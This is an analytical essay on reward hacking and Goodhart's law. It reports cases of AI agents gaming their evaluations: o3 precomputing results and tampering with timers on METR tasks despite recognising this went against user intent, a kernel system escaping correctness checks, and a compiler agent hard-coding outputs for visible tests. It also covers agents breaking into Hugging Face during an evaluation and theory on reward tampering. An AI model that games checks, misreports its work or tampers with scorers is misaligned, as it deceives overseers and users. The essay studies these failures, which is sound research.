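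By METR's count, an early version of o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. All 39 came from three tasks: 6 of 24 runs on the kernel task, 12 of 28 on a task about programming contests, and all 21 on a task that asked o3 to make a script faster. On HCAST, another set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks may also have been harder.

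Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR gave it the script task 20 times with each of five prompts. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. The lowest rate for any prompt was 70%, which is two runs fewer than with the original and could easily be due to chance. The model also seemed to understand what users wanted, at least on the kernel task. When METR asked whether its plan there fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all 10 times.

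METR says its counts of cheating may be too low. It looked for cheating in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The first method found 3 cases and the second found 4, including 2 that both found, for a total of 5 distinct cases. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which would mean that both missed one case, but this is weak evidence because the numbers are so small.

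The other false record was a public one, from a system for writing kernels automatically that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into a kernel. The system checks the kernel's output against PyTorch's, prompts the models to improve on the fastest correct versions, and repeats the process. The speed-up is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. On KernelBench, a collection of 250 such tasks, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on those. Sakana AI claimed a speed-up of 50 or more for a few operations.

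Outsiders tried to reproduce the large speed-ups and failed. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted its system had exploited a flaw in how the scoring code handled memory, which sometimes let it escape the correctness check. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then put the likely gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level" (1.1 to 2 times as fast), according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report.

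In September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a newer Sakana system and a stricter benchmark. It reports an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 of the KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 without the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120. A different system produced these figures, so they don't correct those for the February kernels, but they show how a few false results can raise an average. Five false speed-ups of 60 among 200 tasks would add about 1.5 to the mean and hardly move the median. Sakana's original median of 1.52 may therefore have been roughly right even though the records were false.

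*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, reports that later agents still hid work from the timer or exploited the way it repeats each measurement.

### Wrong metrics and tampered metrics

KernelBench had two kinds of flaw, which need different repairs. The benchmark tests kernels on random inputs, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that on some tasks those inputs can't expose wrong code. One such task is to subtract 2 from a number and replace any negative result with zero. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a program that returns zero without calculating anything will pass and run extremely fast. This flaw is in the metric itself and doesn't involve any interference with the test.

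The same review points out that KernelBench computed the correct answer before it ran the agent's kernel, so the agent's code could retrieve that answer. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that did nothing and still passed because of how the scorer reused memory.

Reward tampering means raising the recorded reward by changing the process that produces the record. Switching off the timer's wait is a clear example, and it counts as both causal and adversarial under the rule for sorting cases. On the script task, o3 worked out the answer in advance and stored it, so the timer was accurate but started after the work was done. That is a causal effect of a badly defined metric rather than tampering, though METR reasonably counts it as cheating. The program that always returns zero looks extremal, because passing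 on random inputs is decent evidence of correctness among kernels that engineers write in good faith, but an agent that searches widely enough will find programs unlike those.

Better test inputs would have caught the program that returns zero, and Lange and colleagues' stricter benchmark varies its inputs. But better inputs wouldn't protect against a disabled timer. That requires running the timing where the agent's code can't reach it, or having the scorer check after the run that its own functions are unchanged, as *SOL-ExecBench* does.

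Hardware limits can also expose a false running time, even when the trick behind it is unknown. A GPU that can move 3 trillion bytes a second needs at least a millisecond to read 3 billion bytes, so a kernel that appears to read them in a microsecond cannot have done so. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends checking whether a claimed speed is plausible. This will catch a false 100-fold speed-up over a well-written baseline, but it may miss a 1.2-fold one.

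### SpecBench and the gap between visible and hidden tests

Most software has no single number like running time, so developers rely on tests. When an agent writes more code than anyone can read, the tests may be the only check left. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much passing them is worth. They set agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked. Zhao and colleagues then ran a hidden set and computed

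Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests passed. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden ones combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. A reference program passes both sets, so full marks are possible.

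In roughly 2,000 runs, every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on the longest tasks. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

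Part of the growth may come from tests covering the larger programs less thoroughly. The averages below are from Zhao and colleagues, except for the last column, which divides one average by the other.

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
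| 25,000 lines or more | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The longest programs are nine times the size of the shortest but have about the same number of visible tests, so an agent working on a long program gets far less information about each part of it. Real projects often have few tests for their size too, so the result is relevant to them, but it doesn't show that length alone makes agents game their tests.

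Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, so the difference must come from stronger models scoring higher on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A weak programmer who gets each feature working separately but can't fit them together will also show a gap, without having gamed anything. They report that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share information about columns and tables.

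Adding harder visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on a C compiler. These mixed results also suggest that lack of skill explains some of the gap.

One run on that compiler task shows a much clearer Goodhart effect. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever candidate had the highest visible score, so it discarded the working compiler. More search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores elsewhere either, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

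People can leave the same kind of hole. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with a well-known collection of over 900 test programs used to check it during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs instead of rejecting them, which the collection had never tested because it contained only valid programs.

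In an earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents optimised 43 GPU kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then used each kernel in the training of a full model. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but training was no faster or failed. The share of tasks with a gain in isolation exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of optimisation and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

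Some of these kernels were useless for training, for instance because they disabled a calculation that learning needs. But others may have been real improvements that were too small to notice. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves 1% overall, and ordinary variation between runs can hide that. Picking the fastest of many noisy timings also produces some imaginary gains, as in the fitness-plan example, so the 73.8% mixes at least three things. Asking the agent to review its own work for cheating lowered the rate from 78.5% to 61.5% at one frequency of review, but it doesn't seem a dependable remedy, because slightly more or less frequent reviews left the rate about the same.

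### Why exploits earned nothing in SWE-Marathon

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to build tests that agents couldn't cheat. Their 20 tasks include rewriting large programs in another language and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. Agents had 2 to 10 hours, and all 13 combinations of model and software solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

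A language model helped audit all 1,300 runs, giving each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of runs, the agent did something that looked like the start of an exploit. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to get around the checks, but none of these runs earned a reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

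Before accepting a task, the designers had an agent look for ways of passing without doing the job, and they fixed whatever it found. During the runs, they restricted network access on some tasks so that agents couldn't download a solution. The tests used for scoring were hidden and stricter than the visible ones. Other checks looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as a program that secretly calls the software it is meant to replace. For some of the copied products, another agent also used the finished application as a customer would, and the final mark was the lower of the two results, so fooling only one check didn't help. On METR's kernel task, by contrast, o3 could read the entire scoring function and interfere with it while it ran.

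With no successes in 132 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 2%. The audit also relies on traces in the transcript or alarms from the checks, so an agent that tailored its code to the visible tests without leaving a trace or setting off an alarm would probably count as honest. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. The auditing model could also see the checks' verdicts, which may have made it less likely to flag accepted work.

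### Cheating in evaluations and in training

None of these scores was a reward. METR notes in a footnote that the models it tests receive nothing for doing well, so their cheating is evidence of what they learned earlier, presumably in training environments that resembled the tests. This is an inference, since outsiders rarely see those environments. METR also considers an alternative explanation, that a model may treat the task as a game that allows unconventional solutions.

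A defence that blocks every exploit in an evaluation may still fail in training. If one exploit in 1,000 got past SWE-Marathon's checks, there would be about an 88% chance of seeing none succeed in 132 attempts, which is the published result. But if a company trained an agent against those checks for a million runs, and the agent submitted an exploit in a tenth of them, about 100 would succeed. Training would then make the successful tricks more common. The agent could learn to use a rare loophole every time, even though the same loophole would spoil only a score or two in an evaluation.

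Cheating in an evaluation misleads the people who read the result. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. To illustrate, a hypothetical model might solve 30% of 100-hour tasks honestly and pass another 30% by cheating. If the cheated runs count as successes, it passes 60% of the tasks and its horizon is longer than 100 hours, but if they count as failures, it passes 30% and its horizon is shorter. The cheated runs don't show how many of those tasks the model would have solved without cheating, which is what anyone trying to measure its ability needs to know.

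In the most serious case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a July 2026 evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI and METR both reported on the incident in August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

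If that judgement is right, the act was aimed at the measurement and counts as adversarial, even if it changed no score. METR inferred the purpose from what the agents did and wrote, so the judgement could be wrong. The nature of the task, which was hacking, may also matter. A year earlier, METR had suggested that models might be especially ready to treat cybersecurity tests as a game because those tests already involve breaking into things. Isolating the scorer better worked in SWE-Marathon, but it protects only the score. Here the agents broke into another company's systems, and cancelling their results afterwards would not have undone that.

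## Why measuring in the world leaves a gap between reward and goal

Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which remove one source of error by replacing an expert's forecast with an observation. But designers still have to decide what to measure, when, and against what baseline, and someone may be able to interfere with the result.

### From goal to reward

Producing a grounded reward takes four steps. Designers choose a quantity to stand for the goal, an instrument measures that quantity, a person or a program records the readings, and a formula turns the record into a reward. Any of these steps can create a gap between the reward and the goal.

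| Step | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Choosing the quantity | Ivabradine slowed the hearts of patients with coronary disease without preventing heart attacks |
| Measuring it | Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air samplers |
| Recording it | Chicago teachers changed pupils' answers after the exam |
| Computing the reward | Cursor discarded broken tool calls, so Composer lost nothing by sending them |

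Better equipment helps with measuring and recording, as China's automated pollution monitors did, but designers still have to choose which quantity to measure and how to turn it into a reward. For example, the formula has to specify a period. In the invented example of a search engine that shows extra adverts, revenue is 1.7% higher than before on day 30 and 1.5% lower on day 90. Both figures are accurate, so the choice of period determines whether the reward favours the extra adverts. The formula may also need a baseline, which no meter could provide at the HFC-23 plants.

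Silver and Sutton cite an argument that even one reward signal may produce broad intelligence if an agent optimises it well enough, because simple goals in a complicated world demand many skills. This argument is about ability, and an agent may need great skill to maximise profit and use some of that skill to deceive customers. Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing a single signal does not seem to give users reliable control over what an agent does, which is one reason they want to combine signals.

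Grounding a reward in consequences also creates a risk that the agent's actions will affect the reading, because the agent acts in the same world as the instrument. Prejudgement largely avoids this risk. A clever description can mislead an expert who rates a plan on paper, but a plan that hasn't been carried out can't have blocked a sensor.

### Accurate measures that reward the wrong work

Employers have a similar problem when they pay people by results. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes designing reward functions as closely related to the principal's problem of designing incentives.

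Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. Let t₁ be the attention he gives to these unmeasured things and t₂ the attention he gives to finishing on time. The value of the job to her is B(t₁, t₂), and the unmeasured part is essential, so

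B(0, t₂) = 0

however fast he works. The builder is also willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it.

A contractor on a fixed wage divides his attention between speed and quality as the homeowner asks. If she adds a bonus for speed, only time spent on speed raises his pay, so he stops caring about quality and the job is worthless to her. The best contract in this model has no bonus, even if she can measure his speed perfectly.

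The model is exaggerated, since few real builders would drop all concern for quality in return for a tiny bonus. But it does predict a difference that Holmstrom and Milgrom point out. Bonuses for finishing on time are surprisingly rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), gives a more damaging example from the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without telling the customers. These accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million and the damage to the bank's reputation cost far more. Counting the accounts more carefully would not have helped, because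 they existed.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI researchers should treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely as poor engineering. Employment contracts also leave out a great deal, but they work as well as they do partly because most employees also count it against an action if other people consider it wrong. An AI agent will do this only if its developers find a way to build it in.

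### How much a distorted metric can achieve

The economist George Baker made this problem precise in papers published in 1992 and 2002. The second, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by its risk, which comes from noise in the measure, and its distortion, which comes from rewarding the wrong mix of actions. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out a simple version of the model, which also works for an AI agent.

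Suppose a health agent advises people with asthma. It puts effort a₁ into encouraging exercise and effort a₂ into encouraging people to use a reliever inhaler when they need it. A negative a₂ means discouraging the inhaler. Both kinds of advice help equally, so the value to users is f·a = a₁ + a₂, with f = (1, 1). The reward is the fall in resting heart rate. Exercise lowers the heart rate and the inhaler raises it a little, so the metric is g·a = a₁ − 0.5a₂, with g = (1, −0.5). Effort uses (a₁² + a₂²)/2 in time and other resources. The strength of the incentive is b.

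The agent chooses its efforts to maximise b times the metric, minus the cost. Its best choice is a = b·g, so it puts b into encouraging exercise and 0.5b into discouraging the inhaler. The net value is then

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2 = 0.5b − 0.625b²

The net value peaks at 0.1 when b = 0.4, falls to zero at b = 0.8 and is negative beyond that. If the designers could reward f directly, the agent would encourage both exercise and the inhaler, and the net value would be 1. The heart-rate reward can achieve at most a tenth of that.

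In general, the best incentive strength is f·g/|g|², and the net value it achieves is

|f|²cos²θ/2

where θ is the angle between f and g. Only the angle limits what the metric can achieve, because the designers can correct for its scale by changing b. The table keeps the goal at f = (1, 1) and varies the metric.

| Effect of inhaler advice on the metric | g | Angle | Best b | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
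| Raises it as much as exercise advice does | (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| None | (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowers it by half as much | (1, −0.5) | 72° | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lowers it by as much | (1, −1) | 90° | 0 | 0 |

These formulas have no term for measurement error. Even a perfect heart monitor would leave the net value at 0.1, because the loss comes from what the reward measures.

A metric can be highly correlated with the goal even when the agent's actions affect the two differently. Gibbons, who writes that "alignment is more important than noise", gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its company's share price. Booms and recessions move both, so they may be highly correlated, but a manager paid on earnings still has a reason to neglect investments that will pay off in ten years.

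Noise can even protect an employer from a distorted metric. Workers usually dislike pay that depends on luck, so in the standard models a noisier measure calls for weaker incentives, which also give workers less reason to exploit the distortion. A company that trains an agent on millions of users can average out most of the noise, so it loses this reason to keep incentives weak even though the metric is still distorted.

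Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting what an agent may do when its work is hard to measure. In the asthma example, the designers could forbid any advice about inhalers, which fixes a₂ at zero. The net value becomes b − b²/2, with a maximum of 0.5, five times what the heart-rate reward achieved without the rule. Some users would lose useful advice, but nobody would be talked out of using an inhaler. Employers can also assign tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weak incentives.

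The comparison with a fixed wage is less exact, because a builder on a fixed wage brings habits and a conscience to the job, whereas an agent that starts with no habits learns nothing from a constant reward. A language model is somewhere in between, because it learns a good deal from human text before anyone trains it on a grounded reward. Leaving a task out of the reward may preserve what the model already does well, as long as the task doesn't compete with something the reward counts.

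Many firms also rely on human judgement. Gibbons notes that Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for paying by the piece, bases about half of a worker's pay on a supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. These assessments come after the work, so they are closer to a grounded reward in the form of a person's report than to the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton criticise.

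### What happens to everything the reward omits

In the asthma example, each discouraged dose of the inhaler does the same amount of harm. In reality, the first missed dose may matter little and a later one may kill. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model that allows harm to vary in this way.

In one model, the world is described by L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it measures those perfectly.

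Their first theorem says that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute outside the reward will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The agent would do this even without being hostile to the attribute, because the attribute uses resources and the reward gives the agent no reason to spend them on it.

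The second theorem gives two conditions under which this is certain to be disastrous. If both hold, optimising the reward will eventually push people's utility down to any given level or below, however low. The first condition is that pushing the world very far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without the first condition, some incomplete rewards need not lead to disaster.

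A small example shows both the early benefit and the later harm. Suppose a social media site cares about revenue x and the well-being of its community y, with x + y at most 2 and

U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y))

The site starts at x = 0 and y = 2, and an agent then maximises revenue alone.

| Revenue x | Well-being y | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.77 |
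| 5 | −3 | −18.1 |

At first the agent raises utility, because the site had too little revenue. If well-being cannot fall below 0, the agent stops there and utility returns to its starting level. If well-being can fall to −3, the outcome is terrible, even though the measure of revenue was accurate throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example also concerns content recommendation and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the reward, and each time optimisation eventually made people worse off. The theorem still applies to Silver and Sutton's plan to combine several signals, because it holds for any reward that omits at least one attribute. But adding sleep and activity to heart rate leaves the agent fewer things to sacrifice, and may reduce or delay the harm.

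The theorem assumes that the agent keeps optimizing to the limit and that nobody changes its reward. A real agent may be unable to go further, or someone may switch it off, while it is still doing good. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but some don't. How far an omitted attribute can fall depends on what the agent controls. A language tutor that neglects everything except the exam can waste a pupil's time and put her off the language, while an agent in charge of a country's power stations could do far more damage.

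Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the agent must hold constant every attribute the reward omits, because any gain in the reward is then a gain in utility. They accept that this is difficult in practice, since the list of things people care about is long and nobody has written it down.

### Learning whether the world or the record matters

These models assume that the agent pursues the quantity its designers chose. But an agent that must infer its goal from its rewards could infer a different one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people.

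Take an agent whose reward rises when a sensor records less carbon dioxide. It can form two hypotheses. Under W, its goal is cleaner air, and under R, its goal is a lower number in the record. As long as the sensor works and nobody interferes with it, both hypotheses predict exactly the same rewards. The data therefore leave their relative probability unchanged:

P(W | data) / P(R | data) = P(W) / P(R)

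The agent could separate the two by altering the record without changing the air. The reward is computed from the record, so it will follow the record, and no result of this experiment can count against R. If the designers notice the tampering and give a low reward, that reward also arrives through the record, and the agent could conclude that it should avoid being caught.

The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks R is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives R a 1% chance and would lose 1 point by testing it. If R is correct, control of the record would add half a point a day for 1,000 days, or 500 points. The expected gain is 0.01 × 500 = 5 points, which is more than the 1 point lost, so the agent should run the test.

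The argument assumes an agent that thinks of R at all, plans far enough ahead to value a test, can run one with little effort and doesn't start out strongly favouring W. A person who sees a thermometer rarely supposes that the goal is the number itself, and an agent trained on human text may share that assumption. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless conclude in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Ambiguity in the data is not enough to support that conclusion, because the agent would also need the power to take control of its reward and to stop people from taking it back.

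They discuss several remedies and have concerns about each. Two of the remedies fit badly with Silver and Sutton's plans. Myopia, making the agent care only about the near future, conflicts with the pair's wish for agents that accept short-term losses over months or years. Imitation learning, in which the agent copies people, would bring back the limit on performance that grounded rewards were supposed to remove.

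*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decisions to whatever those decisions affect, and from there to its reward. If a path leads from a decision to the reward through the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change that function.

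Suppose a factory agent earns 1 point for each tonne of emissions it cuts, as measured by a sensor. It could cut 10 tonnes and earn 10 points. It could block the sensor so that it appears to have cut 50 tonnes and earn 50 points. Or it could rewrite its reward function to return 100 points regardless of emissions. An agent that simply maximises future reward will rewrite the function.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. Rewriting the function then scores zero, because it cuts no emissions. In the diagram, later changes to the function no longer affect what the agent is trying to maximise. The principle doesn't prevent the agent from blocking the sensor, because the current function would still give 50 points for the false reading. Preventing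 that requires a separate principle for the inputs, and they conclude that combining principles can remove the agent's reason for both kinds of tampering.

This is useful for agents that plan with an explicit reward function. But many current models learn by trial and error from the reward they receive. If such a model happens to alter its reward function and receives more reward as a result, training will reinforce that behavior, regardless of the goal the model was pursuing.

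### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner objects that an agent trained on a reward need not pursue it. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training changes the agent after each action by

change in w = η·R·∇log π(a | s)

where w stands for the agent's internal settings, η is a small step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The last term gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. Nothing in the rule requires the agent to know about the reward, let alone want it. An agent that never tries to alter the record gets no reinforcement for doing so.

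Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but most people care about food, company and their children and don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether the analogy with evolution is strong enough to dismiss the worry. The analogy is suggestive, but coding agents can sometimes read the code that scores them, whereas people don't read the formula that evolution applies to them.

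Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The broken tool calls that Cursor reported from Composer in 2026 fit Turner's account, since nothing suggests that Composer had a theory of how Cursor computed its reward. The SWE-Marathon results also fit it, because GPT-5.5 often submitted exploits and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever did. Developers train such models partly on rewards, so a difference this large suggests that reward training does not force a model to chase scores. The difference may also reflect how well each company had blocked exploits during training, or how well each model hid them.

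o3's behavior in METR's 2025 tests is harder to explain as blind habit, because the model seemed to know that its tricks on the kernel task went against the user's intention. METR judged that OpenAI's agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Agents that carry out an attack to learn about a scorer appear to treat the scorer as important in its own right.

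Even these cases don't show that the models were seeking reward, since METR's evaluations gave them none. They may have learned to aim for high scores, or to finish a task by any available means, because doing so had earned reward in training. Turner's objection is a good reason not to treat reward-seeking as inevitable, but it should only slightly reassure anyone designing a grounded reward, because training can strengthen tampering that an agent first tries by accident and can also produce an agent that looks for ways to raise its score.

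One way to tell whether a model exploits a loophole out of habit or because it aims at the score is to close the loophole and see what the model does next. If it has only a habit, it should keep trying the old trick or return to ordinary work. If it aims at the score, it should look for another loophole. Fixing each loophole as it appears could work well against a habit, but would keep failing against a model that aims at the score until no loopholes remained.

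## Which effect dominates as an agent gains leverage

An agent that can change more things can look for more loopholes, which suggests an order for the four Goodhart effects. An agent that only selects among given options should face mainly the regressional effect. If it pushes beyond the observed range, it should also face extremal effects, and if it intervenes in the world, causal ones. Once it can reach instruments, records or people, it should face adversarial effects as well.

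Part of this hypothesis is true by definition, because an agent can't produce a causal effect without intervening or tamper with a record it can't reach. The hypothesis could still be wrong about the size of the damage. If it is right about that too, selection alone is fairly safe, and each effect does more damage than the earlier ones once it becomes possible.

### Selection when errors are rare but huge

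In the fitness-plan example, the regulator lost 29% of the attainable benefit to noise, however many plans it searched. That result assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. Suppose one plan in 10,000 also has a sensor fault that records a score of 100, whatever the plan's true benefit.

| Plans searched | Chance of at least one fault | Benefit of the winner without faults | Average benefit with faults |
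|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 3.10 | about 0 |

The regulator changes nothing in the world and the faults are unrelated to the plans' quality, so the effect is purely regressional. Yet searching 100,000 plans does no better than picking one at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the reward as U = X + V, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

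e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

When the error X is independent of the true value V, the effect of stricter selection depends on their tails. If X's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V among options whose score U exceeds a threshold returns to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises, because a top option's score is then almost always due to an enormous error. If X's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V among the selected options rises without limit.

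El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They find the strong version when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Among options that score at least m, those with goal g have an average score of

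m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

where β measures how fast the tail thins out. With β = 3.5 and m = 11, options with a goal of 1 average 17.7 and options with a goal of 0 average 18.3. The worse options score higher, because they needed a bigger error to get over the threshold and big power-law errors tend to overshoot by more. As selection gets stricter, the average goal first rises and then falls back to where it would be with no selection at all.

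For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a metric with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may already be counterproductive when used to select less than the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. If the errors are normally distributed, selection can be much stricter without making the metric counterproductive.

There is little evidence on whether the errors in real rewards are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models by scoring thousands of random and model-written texts, and then searched for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But those models predict human preferences, whereas a grounded reward such as trading profit is heavy-tailed because financial returns are. Capping the reward would remove the extreme scores, but the agent would then receive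 the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

### When a higher score comes at the goal's expense

The results above assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption. If goal and error are both normally distributed, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is about

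m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, each extra point on the metric brings 0.67 of a point on the goal. With c = 0.5 it brings 0.60. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the metric fades to nothing among the selected options.

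Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error. Otherwise, the goal can fall as the metric rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, so each extra point on the metric comes with a loss of a quarter of a point on the goal. This happens without a heavy tail, because options with large errors tend to be bad ones and the errors vary enough to determine which option scores highest.

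An agent with leverage will often create a negative covariance between error and utility, because the time and money it spends inflating the score can't go toward the goal. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility also explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that language models trained hard against small reward models got worse by the true standard, although the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

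When the error depends on utility, selecting for very high scores can fail to yield high utility, even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the metric is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy only for ordinary ones. The highest scores then belong to ordinary options with lucky errors, and the average utility of the selected options tends to zero as selection gets stronger.

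Two constructed cases are worse still. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and the average goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case, the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average goal falls without limit. These constructions prove that such cases are possible but give no evidence that they are common. Selection alone is therefore fairly safe if the errors are light-tailed and roughly unrelated to the goal, and someone has to check both conditions.

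### What happens when the easy gains run out

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why a proxy reward can help at first and then do harm. It treats an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The behaviours open to the agent form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides it along that face.

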